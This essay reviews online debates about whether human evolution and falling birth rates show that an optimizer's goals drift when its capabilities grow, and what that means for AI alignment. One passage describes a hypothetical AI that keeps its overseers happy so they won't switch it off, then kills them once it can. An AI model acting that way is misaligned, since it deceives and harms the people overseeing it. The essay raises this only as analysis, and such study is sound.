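Early humans have R = 1 million and s = 0.9, which gives 900,000 people. Their descendants invent farming, sanitation and contraception. R rises to 100 billion and s falls to 0.08, which gives 8 billion people. The score rises almost 9,000-fold, even though the share of their capacity that people put into reproduction falls by more than 90%. If R then rises another tenfold while s drops to 0.0001, the population falls to 100 million.

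At the second stage, Cannell's conclusion is correct in the sense that misalignment did not cancel what brains achieved, because the loss from the falling s was much smaller than the gain from the rising R. But a high score does not show that s is high, or that s will not fall further as R grows. One commenter under the post accepted the human case as, at most, an existence proof that optimizers of fairly limited power can be aligned.

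Human numbers are still some evidence against a strong version of the argument from evolution, which says that any gap between an inner optimizer's goals and the outer objective wipes out performance on that objective as soon as the inner optimizer becomes capable. Humans have been capable enough to reach the Moon, and there are 8 billion of them, so the gap has not wiped out their genes.

### Why the score could be high when most individuals fail

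Cannell accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy". He seems to have in mind an engineer who declares a superbly working machine a failure because it lacks a part he would have included. On this view, a brain whose only instruction was to maximize fitness would probably have been a bad design, so the lack of one is no evidence that evolution failed. Cannell argues that condoms are no evidence of failure either, because the species multiplied despite contraception. People have used something like condoms for at least 5,000 years, and many premodern peoples knew of contraceptive herbs, so he supposes that humans have had some such knowledge from the beginning.

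The charge is fair against anyone who infers failure from the missing goal alone. Soares instead infers that without the goal, nothing keeps behaviour on course when conditions change. The history of contraception is a better answer to him, though 5,000 years is a small part of the species' history, and a method can exist long before it is cheap and reliable enough to affect birth rates. Cannell goes too far when he adds that evolution is a superhuman optimizer whose designs are often beyond human comprehension, because one could defend any trait that way, including a taste for sugar strong enough to make people ill.

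Cannell argues that brains use proxies because their computing power is limited. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. To choose a meal by its effect on fitness, it would have to predict how each dish would change the number of its owner's descendants and relatives over generations, and do the same for every other decision. Cannell thinks that a reasoner of this kind "fails miserably" on such a small computer, and that a person whose brain learns many simpler drives, each useful in certain situations, will leave more descendants on the same power. He refers to shard theory, which describes human values as a collection of such learned drives.

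This is close to Symons's point about the chess program whose only instruction is "win". It explains well why people get hungry instead of calculating, but it explains less when the calculation is easy. A man needs little computation to see that donating to a sperm bank could give him more children, and a brain with fitness among its goals could calculate in such cases while still relying on hunger to guide eating.

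Cannell describes the brain as having many layers of protection against misalignment, each of which fails in many people, perhaps most, without much harm to the species. The last layer is a conscious wish for descendants. He sees it in the commandment to "be fruitful and multiply", in the old nobility's talk of bloodlines, and in an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin. In a footnote he mentions that he is about to have a child, "for reasons I cannot fully yet articulate". He thinks the drive sometimes works without any conscious plan, as in Elon Musk, who is on track for very high fitness without seeming to aim at it. TekhneMakre grants that people like Musk are evidence that something in humans keeps track of how many offspring they have, but asks how many sperm donations Musk could make if he tried.

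The Sumerian is a better example than Musk, because he wanted something very close to fitness. Another commenter asked whether a system that wants Y, which is closely related to X, will end up producing a lot of X. The commenter thought the answer depends on what X and Y are, and that a system with enough power to reshape the world has more room to get Y without X. Having several layers helps only if they don't all fail under the same conditions.

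The same problem affects Cannell's argument about large populations. He treats individual failure as normal, as he does in his reply to Gwern about sperm banks. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and he estimates that over half of women but perhaps under half of men have reproduced. If everyone reproduced at the same rate, selection would have no differences to act on. In the dialogue he goes further and says that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is almost completely misaligned.

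A population can be aligned with fitness even if each person in it looks misaligned, because individual differences can cancel out in the average. Suppose each person's behaviour includes a push of 0.1 towards fitness and a push of about 1 in a random direction. Any one person looks misaligned, since the random push is ten times as strong. In the average over 10,000 people, the random pushes mostly cancel and shrink to about 0.01 (1 divided by the square root of 10,000), while the push towards fitness is still 0.1 and is now ten times as strong as the remaining random push. Cannell argues in a comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that, in general, if many agents share power and each is even slightly aligned on average, the population approaches full alignment as it grows. He assumes that their selfish aims point in different directions.

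That assumption is doubtful for humans. People share most of their drives, so a new technology that exploits one of them pushes nearly everyone the same way, and averaging does not remove a shared error. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that the country-specific trends driving fertility are now negative in 219 of 236 countries, and none are levelling off. Random individual departures from fitness would not produce that pattern. Cannell does not rely only on averaging, though. He also imagined a single medieval person gaining magical power over the whole world, and still gave a 50% to 90% chance that the result would score reasonably well on fitness.

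### Looking for extinct civilizations

Cannell describes how evolution could have failed. A species would reach human-like intelligence and culture, become "too intelligent to reproduce", and die out. If this happened often, he would expect traces such as intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly vanished, the ruins of cities built by relatives of elephants, or a forgotten whale Atlantis. He knows of no such traces.

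He admits to an observer selection effect, meaning that the evidence people can see depends on their being there to see it. Even if nearly every intelligent species in the universe died out in this way, any species able to discuss the question would be one that had not, or not yet. Human survival is therefore weak evidence about how often such species fail. Even without this effect, it would be a single case, and a process that fails half the time still has an even chance of succeeding on a single try.

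The missing ruins are different, because humans could have evolved on a planet where earlier civilizations had died out. They could be good evidence, but only if other species had got far enough to fail. Suppose that n of them did, that each had a probability p of dying out this way, and that ruins last. The chance of finding no ruins is then

(1 − p)^n

Nobody knows of any other species on Earth that built a technological culture, so n appears to be zero. In that case, the chance of an empty record is 1 whatever p is, so the empty record is no evidence about how often failure occurs. If there had been ten such species and p were 0.5, the chance would be about one in a thousand, and an empty record would be strong evidence that p is lower than 0.5.

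A commenter replying to Cannell under the post raised a similar doubt, listing three possible explanations for the missing ruins. Misalignment might be rare, it might be common among intelligent species but intelligence itself is rare, or intelligent species might usually move beyond biology, so that the first one on a planet is also the last. The commenter did not know which was correct, but leaned towards a combination of the second and third. Only the first would make the record evidence that evolution usually succeeds, so if the commenter is right, the extinction test gives Cannell's title very little support.

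In a footnote, Cannell suggests that observer selection may favour his view. Successful civilizations would probably run many simulations of their own history, and failed ones would run none, so people who find themselves in a history like ours are more likely to be in the past of a successful civilization. This argument depends on whether such civilizations would want to run these simulations and whether the simulated people would be conscious.

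The test is also slow to detect a failure, because a species on its way to extinction could still count as a great success by Cannell's criterion for centuries. If women everywhere had 1.5 children, the population would shrink by a little under 30% per generation. After twenty generations, or about 600 years, there would still be almost 10 million people, more than twenty for every chimpanzee alive today. This example is only an illustration, but *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) concludes that low birth rates are likely to last, since those that have fallen low have not recovered. Several commenters under Cannell's post expected natural selection to reverse the decline eventually, as groups that have many children, such as the Amish, make up more of each generation.

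### Technology and what people want

TekhneMakre's main reply in the dialogue is that the human population reached 8 billion as a side effect of technology. People invent technology for all sorts of reasons, and it gives them power that is useful for almost any goal. Some of that power happens to produce more people. TekhneMakre calls such successes instrumental and says they shouldn't count as alignment.

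People who cared only about comfort and music would still want reliable harvests, clean water and cures for infections. Once they had these, most of their babies would survive, and if they enjoyed sex and had no good contraception, their population would grow rapidly. People who cared only about having descendants would invent the same things and multiply too. Since both groups would grow, population growth is poor evidence about which group humans resemble.

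Cattle and mountain gorillas show even more clearly that a species' numbers can rise for reasons other than its own goals. One of Cannell's defenders proposed total body mass as a measure of evolutionary success and noted that only cattle exceed humans by that measure, because people breed them for food. Mountain gorillas owe much of their recent population growth to conservation. Neither is a direct counterexample to Cannell's argument, which is about a species that itself reshaped the world, but the number of cattle still isn't evidence of what cattle want.

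TekhneMakre suggests finding out what people want by looking at what they do when instrumental needs don't constrain them. Some commenters thought the answer was obvious, since people with the most freedom to choose their family size tend to have small families. But according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution quotes, birth rates have recently fallen mainly outside the rich countries, and mainly among women with little money or schooling. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. If so, many small families reflect what people can afford as well as what they want, and birth rates are less direct evidence for TekhneMakre's side. TekhneMakre also appeals to feelings, such as the revulsion many people would feel at a humanity made up entirely of copies of themselves, which someone who wanted to spread their genes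 should find delightful.

Cannell answers that motives are irrelevant, and has evolution quote Yoda from *Star Wars*: "Do. Or do not. There is no try." He argues that someone who leaves no children gets the same score whether they died young or chose not to have any, because the choice is just the failure of a different organ. He also objects to TekhneMakre's remark that technology has "temporarily" increased the number of DNA copies, because the word assumes a future collapse that nobody has observed. TekhneMakre replies that misalignment is exactly about what a person is trying to do, and that people's stated and felt intentions are evidence that already exists.

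Cannell is right that motives add nothing when judging how well evolution has done so far. But Soares was warning about what an optimizer will do with abilities it does not have yet, and predicting that requires knowing its goals, not just its past score. Two species might be equally numerous, one because it wants descendants and the other because its comforts require a large workforce. Once machines could do the work, the second species would lose its reason to stay numerous, while the first would still want descendants.

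Cannell's best evidence on this point is that human drives have already been through one enormous distribution shift. He dates the end of the ancestral environment to about 10,000 years ago, and the human population has grown many times over since then. If those drives worked only in the ancestral environment, they should have failed at some point between the start of farming and industrialization. But for nearly all of that time, people had no dependable way to have sex without also having children. The period since they gained one is the first large test of whether the same drives still lead people to reproduce, and so far birth rates have mostly fallen.

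Cannell and TekhneMakre disagreed about how well humans had done on fitness, but both assumed that evolution had selected for fitness. A month later, Kaj Sotala questioned that assumption.

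## The claim that evolution selected traits, not fitness

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala argues that natural selection never optimized people for fitness, so their failure to pursue it is unsurprising and doesn't show that anything went wrong. He agrees that genes with high fitness spread. But in his model, selection at any given time favours particular traits, accidents of the environment determine which ones, and fitness is a number that biologists can calculate to see how strongly selection favours each. On this view, there is reason to expect evolved minds to want the particular things that selection favoured wanting, such as living children, but not to want fitness itself.

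Sotala draws the opposite conclusion about AI from Soares. People still want most of what their ancestors wanted despite becoming far more capable, so he takes the human case as weak evidence that an AI will keep the goals its training favoured. His alternative title for the post is "Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties". He also says he would be cautious about drawing any strong conclusions from the analogy.

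### Breeding light moths

Sotala imagines breeding peppered moths and preferring light ones. He assumes that a single gene controls their colour and comes in two variants, or alleles, one light and one dark. Every moth carries two copies. Two light copies make a light moth, two dark copies make a dark one, and one of each makes a moth somewhere in between.

At the start there are 100 moths, and 60% of the copies of the gene are light. He breeds every moth that looks light enough to him, which means all of the moths with two light copies, 75% of the mixed ones and 50% of those with two dark copies. Some moths look lighter than their genes suggest, perhaps because other genes or the environment also affect colour. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm), each carrying one copy of the gene.

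| Copies carried | Moths | Share that breed | Moths that breed | Light gametes | Dark gametes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 100% | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 75% | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele's share of the gene pool rises from 0.6 to

5,400 / (5,400 + 2,600) = 0.675

To get an allele's fitness, Sotala divides its copies among the gametes by its copies among the original moths. There were 120 light copies at the start (two in each of 36 moths and one in each of 48) and 80 dark ones, so the fitnesses are

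light: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The average over all 200 copies is 40. If he applies the same rule to the next generation, and the moths mate at random, the average rises to almost 42, because more of the copies are now light. Selection therefore raises the population's mean fitness here, but Sotala still finds it strange to say that he is optimizing for his moths' fitness. He is optimizing for lightness, and the gap between 45 and 32.5 measures how strongly.

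If the breeder preferred dark moths instead and reversed the percentages, the dark allele would have a fitness of 42.5 and the light one 30. An allele's fitness is just the number of copies that get through for each copy at the start, so the allele for whatever a breeder prefers has the higher fitness, which Sotala calls tautological.

He then replaces the breeder with birds. Suppose 1% of a light moth's offspring in a sooty city survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring. The fitness of light moths is then 0.01 × 300 = 3. If dark colouring raises survival to 1.33%, the fitness of dark moths is 4. If the two types start in equal numbers, dark moths will make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations. The equations are the same whether a breeder or birds do the selecting, so Sotala thinks it is more accurate here too to say selection optimized the moths for dark colour,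 or more abstractly for a colour that fits their environment.

Sotala's main critic in the thread accepted nearly all of this biology and agreed that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand. But the critic thought the argument failed when it moved from the breeder to the birds, because cause and effect run differently in the two cases. A breeder could pick "light" or "dark" at random and then arrange the breeding so that the chosen colour had the higher fitness. In the wild, chance determines the environment, and the colour that spreads is the one that helps moths survive and reproduce there. Survival and reproduction therefore seem closer to what selection optimizes than any list of colours.

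The critic is probably right. If we know that selection favours whatever helps moths survive and reproduce, we can expect light moths to come back when the air gets cleaner, as they did. We would have no reason to expect this if we knew only that selection had favoured dark moths. Sotala concedes much of this point with the more abstract wording "a colour that fits their environment", because that target stays the same when the soot comes and goes.

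Philosophers of biology have a similar disagreement. According to Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, some definitions make selection depend on differences in fitness, as distinct from how many offspring organisms actually have, while others make it depend on a trait having a causal role. Both kinds have been in the literature for decades, so Sotala's description of selection is at least respectable. But the choice of definition doesn't affect how people would behave under new conditions.

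### Selection that changes direction

Sotala collects cases, mostly from a biology textbook, in which evolution lacks the steady push one might expect if it had a single target. Light moths were the norm in England until factories blackened some of the cities, where dark moths then had better camouflage and became more common. When pollution fell, the light ones took over again. The fundamental theorem of natural selection implies that selection tends to raise a population's mean fitness, assuming that the favoured trait stays the same. The moths' mean fitness rose as one colour spread, fell when the pollution changed, and rose again as the other colour spread.

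Some bacteria go through a similar cycle without any change in weather or soot. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote can kill its competitors and take over. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin is a waste of energy, and bacteria that stop making it grow faster. When few bacteria make the toxin, the antidote is a waste too, and bacteria lose it. The population is then defenceless, so a strain with both can take over again.

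Selection can even lower a population's mean fitness. Sotala's example is a bush that produces a lot of fruit. A few bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, leaving more water and nutrients for the taller plants. Growing a trunk takes energy that could have gone into fruit, but it is still an advantage while most neighbours are bushes. Eventually the whole population is trees that shade one another, and each produces fewer offspring than the bushes did.

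One commenter replied that ordinary game theory explains the trees. When one spectator at a football match stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, until everyone is standing and nobody sees any better than before, even though each of them wanted a better view. Similarly, the trees show that selection doesn't always make a population more fertile, but at every step the variant that spread was the one that left more offspring than its rivals.

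Sotala's main critic objected instead that what gets rewarded can change in machine learning too. Sotala had contrasted evolution with training an AI to classify pictures, where the engineers always reward the same thing. The critic agreed about picture classifiers but thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, was much more like evolution, especially when several programs learn by competing. For example, early in training, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo might learn a tactic that beats weak opponents, but the tactic would stop earning rewards once all its opponents knew how to defend against it.

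Sotala answered that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, and only its strategies change. He thought the bacteria were more like a program rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently, and then for winning again. The critic found this confusing, because a winning board looks very different depending on how the opponent plays, just as surviving and reproducing look very different depending on the local hazards. Sotala replied that on every winning board, AlphaGo has more territory than its opponent. The critic had already suggested that successful reproduction likewise always looks like having a lot of children.

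Sotala's different treatment of the two cases is hard to justify. At every stage of the bacterial cycle, the strain that spreads is the one whose members leave more descendants. Making the toxin and not making it are both strategies for doing this, and each succeeds against certain competitors. They appear to be opposite targets only if one has already chosen to describe selection in terms of toxins.

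Another commenter used fur to show that both descriptions can apply to the same process. Animals do better with long fur in a cold place and with short fur after they move to a warm one. But throughout, selection has also favoured the rule "if it is cold, grow long fur, otherwise short", and some animals do follow it. In principle, one could write out all of inclusive fitness as an enormous rule of this kind, which selection would always have favoured. Animals don't evolve the whole rule because it is too complicated. A dragonfly's brain is too small to represent it, and a bigger brain would need more energy than a dragonfly's way of life allows.

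This commenter concluded that nobody in evolution's place could have selected for fitness "itself" instead of for fur and hunger, because selecting for fitness means favouring whatever simple traits raise it. A third commenter argued similarly that if evolution's real target is whatever traits are currently spreading, then by the same standard a neural network's real target is whatever change to its internal numbers lowers its error score on the current batch of examples. Both processes can be described in Sotala's more detailed way, so that description can't distinguish them.

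Sotala has a better argument for treating AlphaGo and humans differently. In the thread, he pointed out that every reward AlphaGo received pushed it towards winning positions, and that it had the cognitive capacity to work towards them from the start. Evolution never shaped the human mind so directly. Selection gave people many competing motives, some closely connected to reproduction, like wanting children, and others only remotely connected, like wanting to make great art. It did not start them with surviving offspring as their only goal and then make them better at achieving it. The critic doubted that even AlphaGo has an abstract goal of winning, and suspected that it has many separate drives for different situations on the board. Sotala expected the same, but thought that consistent rewards would still have pushed all of these drives in one direction.

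### What people still want

Sotala thinks the argument from evolution works well if one replaces fitness with particular motives. Selection favoured people who cared about their offspring, and many parents think hard about how to keep their children alive. In some circumstances it favoured sexual jealousy, and in those circumstances people try to stop their partners from having sex with others. Even playing computer games comes from old desires to pass the time, enjoy a good story, see other people or feel competent.

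Under Sotala's post, another commenter imagined an anthropologist studying humans 100,000 years ago. The anthropologist would have noticed empathy, parental instincts and a taste for revenge, rather than an effort to have as many babies as possible, and might have correctly predicted that these traits would survive changes in culture. A different commenter proposed treating evolution as many small optimizers, one of which selects for not being killed by spiders. Some of these optimizers have produced minds whose goals closely resemble what they select for, since most people care a lot about whether their own children die. The commenter claimed only that this made it more likely that gradient descent could sometimes give an AI the right values.

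This approach is weak because one can name the target after seeing the result. A reader of the post asked what a false prediction from Sotala's way of thinking would look like. For example, evolution selected for two eyeballs, and people have two eyeballs. The reader then suggested that the interesting claim might be that people still value many of the same things in a very different environment. That claim could have been false, so it is a better reading of Sotala. But it concerns how stable human motives are after evolution has produced them, and an engineer could not use it to predict which motives a selection process will produce.

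Sotala applies his view to contraception, a central example for both Soares and Yudkowsky. In his reading, Yudkowsky's version assumes that effective birth control is recent, that people had children mainly because they wanted sex, and that only modern people care so much about things other than children. He thinks all three assumptions are false. Sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, because a newborn needs years of care to survive. People must also have wanted to have children, or at least to look after them once they were born.

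His main evidence is that people without modern contraception have limited their families by killing or neglecting infants. *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which he quotes at length, reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, dispose of about a fifth of their children. They move constantly through dangerous jungle, where the father must supply much of the food and the mother must watch each child closely. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, women customarily have several brief affairs before settling with one man, and they often bury the children of these affairs immediately after birth. During one period of fieldwork, 54 of 141 Ayoreo births (38%) ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed each family three children.

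Farmers usually want larger families. According to the same book, people have many children when relatives do much of the childcare and when the children's work soon makes up for what it takes to raise them. Foragers have to carry their small children, who remain unproductive well into their teens, whereas farmers' children can soon work and herders' children can look after a flock. Sotala concludes that selection gave humans a way of weighing children against other things, which leads to small families in some conditions and large ones in others. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is making modern people more like foragers again. If so, people who have few children are using the same evolved weighting that humans always have, and the contraceptive pill has helped them get around farmers' taboos against infanticide.

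Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 22% of those polled neither had nor wanted children, and infers that the other 78% either have them or want them. This inference is slightly too strong, because some people are undecided and others have children they did not plan to have. Even if it is right, it doesn't show how many children people want. If 78% of women had two children each and the rest had none, the average would be 1.56, well below replacement. The figure is good evidence that most people still want children, but not that this desire still affects reproduction as it used to.

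### Infanticide as a substitute for contraception

Gwern thought the comparison with infanticide was an especially bad part of the post. Pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy, so a woman who carries a child for nine months and then loses it has borne most of the burden of reproduction without gaining a surviving child. Gwern called infanticide just about the worst form of contraception short of the woman's own death. He argued that contraception has large effects wherever people introduce it because it avoids the risk and strain of pregnancy.

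Sotala replied that he had not meant that the two were equivalent or that infanticide had no serious disadvantages. Another commenter thought Gwern had exaggerated the danger of childbirth, and cited a German midwife who recorded one maternal death in 350 births. At that rate, a woman who gave birth six times would have had about a 1.7% chance of dying from it. One midwife's records are weak evidence, but even if the risk was this low, the months of pregnancy and the extra food would still make infanticide a very wasteful way to have fewer children.

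The two methods also act at different times. Sotala lists a desire to protect and care for children among the things that selection gave people, and a crying newborn should trigger it. A mother who wants to abandon her baby has to overcome that desire, and often also the taboos that Sotala's main critic mentioned. A woman who takes a contraceptive pill never faces that situation. Having more than one motive for raising children may therefore have protected reproduction in ancestral times but not today, because contraception acts before most of these motives come into play.

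One commenter suspected that Sotala's examples were cherry-picked, and doubted that ancient societies typically killed one child in three. Even if the rates were typical, they would not show that foragers preferred other things to descendants. Another commenter noted that birds of prey let some of their young starve when prey is scarce. A bird that tried to feed the whole brood in a bad year might lose all of it. Similarly, an Ache mother who can carry only one small child may end up with more surviving children if she gives up a newborn than if she tries to raise two at once. Infanticide could then increase her fitness, but it is harder to argue that having a small family does so for most people in rich countries.

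Several commenters mentioned forager birth rates. One was willing to bet that forager societies, unlike many industrial societies today, did not have fertility below replacement. This is almost certainly true in the long run, since a population that fails to replace itself for long enough disappears. But replacement fertility is compatible with high rates of infanticide. If a woman bears eight children, the parents kill a fifth of them, as among the Ache, and half of the rest die young, a little over three still grow up. At the infanticide rate anthropologists recorded among the Ayoreo, about two and a half would.

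This makes Hanson's comparison less helpful to Sotala than it first appears. Foragers may have wanted fewer children than farmers did, but they still wanted and raised enough to replace themselves. If modern people weigh their desires in the same way but have too few children to replace themselves, then that weighting now has a different effect on fitness, which Soares and Yudkowsky could accept.

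### The weak and the strong argument

Sotala's main critic knew of no one who claimed that people had suddenly acquired new drives. As the critic understood it, the argument from evolution requires only that the old drives now have different consequences. Painting on cave walls may once have helped a group find food. Someone who turns down a better-paid job to become a painter is acting on the same drive in much the same way, but doing so no longer helps them survive.

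Sotala first replied that he disagreed with parts of this but had trouble working out why, and that he wasn't sure which of the two of them was confused. Later he wrote that he thought people had been conflating two arguments, and that his own post was muddled because it did the same.

The weak argument is that a drive operates regardless of why selection favoured it, and its consequences may change when circumstances do. So engineers who train an AI to pursue a goal in one context have no particular reason to expect it to keep pursuing that goal once the context has changed enough. Sotala fully accepted this argument and said his post had little bearing on it.

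The strong argument is that people now do things completely divorced from what evolution selected them for, so engineers have strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its intended goal until it is practically unrecognizable. Sotala rejected this argument. He wrote that it differed from the weak one in "the implied sharpness of the left turn". Under the weak argument, behaviour may drift by an unknown amount, while under the strong one, human history is evidence that the drift will be catastrophic by default. He allowed that perhaps nobody had intended the strong argument, but he had understood the posts he read that way and expected that others had too.

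He thought the strong argument was hard to maintain if people still act on all their old drives in somewhat different proportions. He granted that falling birth rates could be seen as a bigger change, but he gave more weight to the fact that most people still want children and deliberately plan to have them, especially since birth rates have been falling for only a short time. He also thought the strong argument requires evolution to have had one consistent target. If it had none, that alone would explain why people pursue so many different things, without any left turn.

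The critic answered that the weak argument "simply is the only and sufficient argument" for inner misalignment and a very sharp left turn. The critic did not think it mattered whether training had a single goal or whether that goal kept changing.

This concession removes much of the apparent disagreement. Sotala had set out to show that the argument from evolution rests on a false premise, and he ended up endorsing a version without that premise. However, he and the critic wanted the weak argument to support conclusions of different strength. It shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. It doesn't show how often the behaviour will turn bad or how bad it will be, and Sotala was right that observing that people use condoms isn't enough to estimate either. To get from "may change" to "very sharp", the critic needed to explain how old drives can lead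 to completely new behaviour.

### Old drives and new behaviour

The critic arranged drives by how precisely they specify what to do. Breathing is at one end, where the goal and the behaviour are practically the same. Abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are at the other end. They specify almost nothing about how to satisfy them, so people have to work that out by reasoning. In the ancestral environment, a desire for knowledge might lead someone to try every plant to see which were edible. Today it can lead people to read books or launch rockets, behaviours that evolution never had a chance to reinforce.

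The critic's main example was the eradication of disease. For nearly all of history, people could do little to wipe out a disease because they did not know how diseases worked. They often blamed the gods or came to terms with illness as best they could. Then, almost instantly by evolution's standards, they learned to manufacture microscopic things in huge quantities, set up international organizations, and eradicated smallpox. The drives behind this were old, and people had only just learned enough to act on them in this way, but to an outside observer it would look as though humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

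People can also change their own circumstances. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes interprets Soares and Yudkowsky as describing a "massive self-generated distribution shift", in which people's discoveries gave them options their ancestors never had, such as video games and hormonal birth control. If so, a capable mind with abstract drives will keep creating new conditions for those drives to act in.

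Sotala agreed that old drives can produce behaviour unlike anything in the ancestral environment, but he didn't think this amounted to a sharp left turn in people's values. Such a turn should have made the values of modern people and their distant ancestors unrecognizable to each other, yet modern readers can still follow the motives of the characters in Homer or *Gilgamesh*. People in the distant past who heard about a group with magic powerful enough to destroy diseases forever might wonder why it did not keep the cure for its own tribe, but they would understand why anyone would want one. The settlers of the Pacific islands, who made long voyages into the unknown, would have understood two tribes racing to reach the Moon.

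Sotala considered a harder case, a tribal warrior who values killing and enslaving his neighbours and would despise office workers. He suggested that fighting had been the warrior's way of getting love, respect and power, and that the warrior had come to find it beautiful because it worked. If the warrior could accept that modern society offers other ways to get these things, he might dislike it less. Sotala concluded that if an AI carried its drives into new situations as humans have done, people would generally be happy with the result.

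The examples are good evidence that human motives have lasted. But they compare modern people with earlier people, whereas the argument from evolution compares people with the process that selected them. The critic had already described an AI whose values would match those of its earlier versions but not those of its makers. From the beginning, it wants to make tiny metallic squiggles. While people can still switch it off, it makes them happy so that they won't. Once they can't, it kills them and makes squiggles. An early version of this AI would recognize the later one's values as its own, even though the later one had killed its makers.

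Sotala's reassurance therefore depends on the AI having had the right drives before its circumstances changed. He has some reason for optimism. Selection for raising children produced people who love children for their own sake, not only people who look after them to avoid punishment. The critic's squiggles are hypothetical, and the critic doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce anything like them. But selection also produced the desire for sex, and someone studying the behaviour of early humans would have struggled to tell which of their motives would still lead to descendants in a world with contraception.

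If selection did favour particular traits, it should be possible to say which ones mattered most and how well people still pursue them. In 2024, other writers proposed survival and social status.

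## The 2024 claims about survival and social status

In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks humans are doing "staggeringly well" by the broad target of continued existence. She thinks the usual complaint about humans judges them by too narrow a target, spreading their genes. She opens with that complaint, writing that if people cared about spreading their genes, they would use the wealth of this age to raise families of fifty children, not to pamper dogs and furnish expensive sitting rooms.

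In March 2024 Eli Tyre proposed a different target in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, which grew out of a dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Tyre accepts that people do badly on fitness, but argues that evolution also gave them an abstract goal, social status, which they still pursue in a world their ancestors would not recognise. Unlike Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, neither the survival claim nor the status claim relies on a count of gene copies, so falling birth rates are less of a problem for them.

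### Selection for existence

Grace treats the natural selection of genes as one case of a more general process, in which the things we find in the world are those that are good at existing. Examples include genes that build animals that survive and breed, chemical elements that don't fall apart, ideas that people think of and remember, tools that are easy to copy, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. She acknowledges that this may not be the dictionary definition.

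If selection favours existing, then it made humans for that. Grace thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, though she also sees a large chance that it will destroy itself first. She is surprised that humanity got this far, because selection gave people makeshift urges that worked in 200,000 BC, and one might have expected them to be useless by 2023. Taking over the universe is also a very narrow target that few kinds of thing could hit. She grants that creatures obsessed with the survival of their species would probably do better.

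Gwern replied that this was just group selection (the idea that selection favours what is good for a whole group) relabelled as existence. Selection favours genes that gain on their rivals, even if the group dies out as a result. If a variant goes from 10 animals in a population of 100 to 20 in a population of 50, it has spread even though the population has halved. Gwern added that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population, has no term for total existence.

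Another commenter agreed with Gwern but doubted that the reply addressed what mattered to Grace. She had said she meant something broader than the selection of genes, so a point about genes doesn't refute her definition, but it does weaken her reason for surprise. Rocks collect at the bottoms of mountains because they roll down and stop there, but competition between genes built human brains. If that competition did not select for the species' survival, then it did not make humans "for existing", and humanity's good prospects must have some other explanation.

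A third commenter argued that surviving and colonizing the galaxy are useful for almost any goal, so it is no surprise that humans want to do both. TekhneMakre had made much the same reply to Cannell about technology. The third commenter would be far more optimistic about AI if people only wanted it to pursue a goal that it would have found useful anyway.

The commenter who had agreed with Gwern thought that Grace's argument did not weaken the warning about AI. It might show that AIs will eventually be very good at surviving, but not that they will do anything close to what their makers trained them to do. This is the most damaging reply, because an AI that got rid of its makers and lasted a billion years would do very well on Grace's target. A reader of Dynomight's *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, which Tyre's post inspired, accepted roughly this consequence. The reader thought that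 evolution favours whatever is stable, and that a surviving civilization would be doing what evolution "wants" even if rogue AIs had replaced the people in it.

One of Grace's commenters distinguished the alignment of humanity as a whole from that of individual humans. Humanity may well be aligned with continued existence, but because it is an evolving population, this comes close to saying that natural selection is aligned with itself. Individuals do want to leave lasting things behind, such as children, music and mausoleums, but the commenter thought that for most people this was one desire among many, and often a means to something else, such as status. If so, individuals are misaligned even with Grace's broader target.

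### Could humans fail Grace's test?

Under a second posting of the essay, a commenter listed several rules that would all have produced the same evolutionary history. Evolution might have been rewarding:

- copies of genes in physical DNA
- copies in physical DNA or in accurate simulations of it
- copies in anything that works like DNA, whatever its chemistry
- the existence and spread of things in general

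If people later replaced their DNA with a synthetic material or uploaded themselves into computers, they would score high under some of these rules and zero under others. The commenter saw no point in looking for the rule that captures the true essence of natural selection, and thought it better to ask which rule most resembles the situation of programmers building a powerful AI. The commenter's answer was that none of them do.

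Grace got her target from a general view about what persists, not from a list of things that modern people happen to do, and another commenter noted that Bouchard had proposed something similar in a 2004 doctoral thesis. To that extent, she identified it independently. But evolutionary history fits the other rules equally well. Her essay also starts from the impression that humans look surprisingly well aligned, which is a reason to be suspicious of a target that confirms it.

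It is also hard to say what failure would look like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness describes an old objection to evolutionary theory. If biologists define the fittest organisms as those that leave the most offspring, then saying that the fittest leave the most offspring is a tautology. Grace's general principle has a similar weakness, because anything anyone can observe has already managed to exist.

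Her claim about the future is not a tautology, because it would be false if humans died out in the next few centuries and left nothing behind. Other outcomes are harder to judge, because she would also count the survival of "some important aspects of our being" as success and doesn't say which aspects matter. Our species has lasted only about 300,000 years so far, while some rocks have lasted 4 billion, so nearly all of the "staggering" success would have to come in the future.

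### Status as an abstract goal

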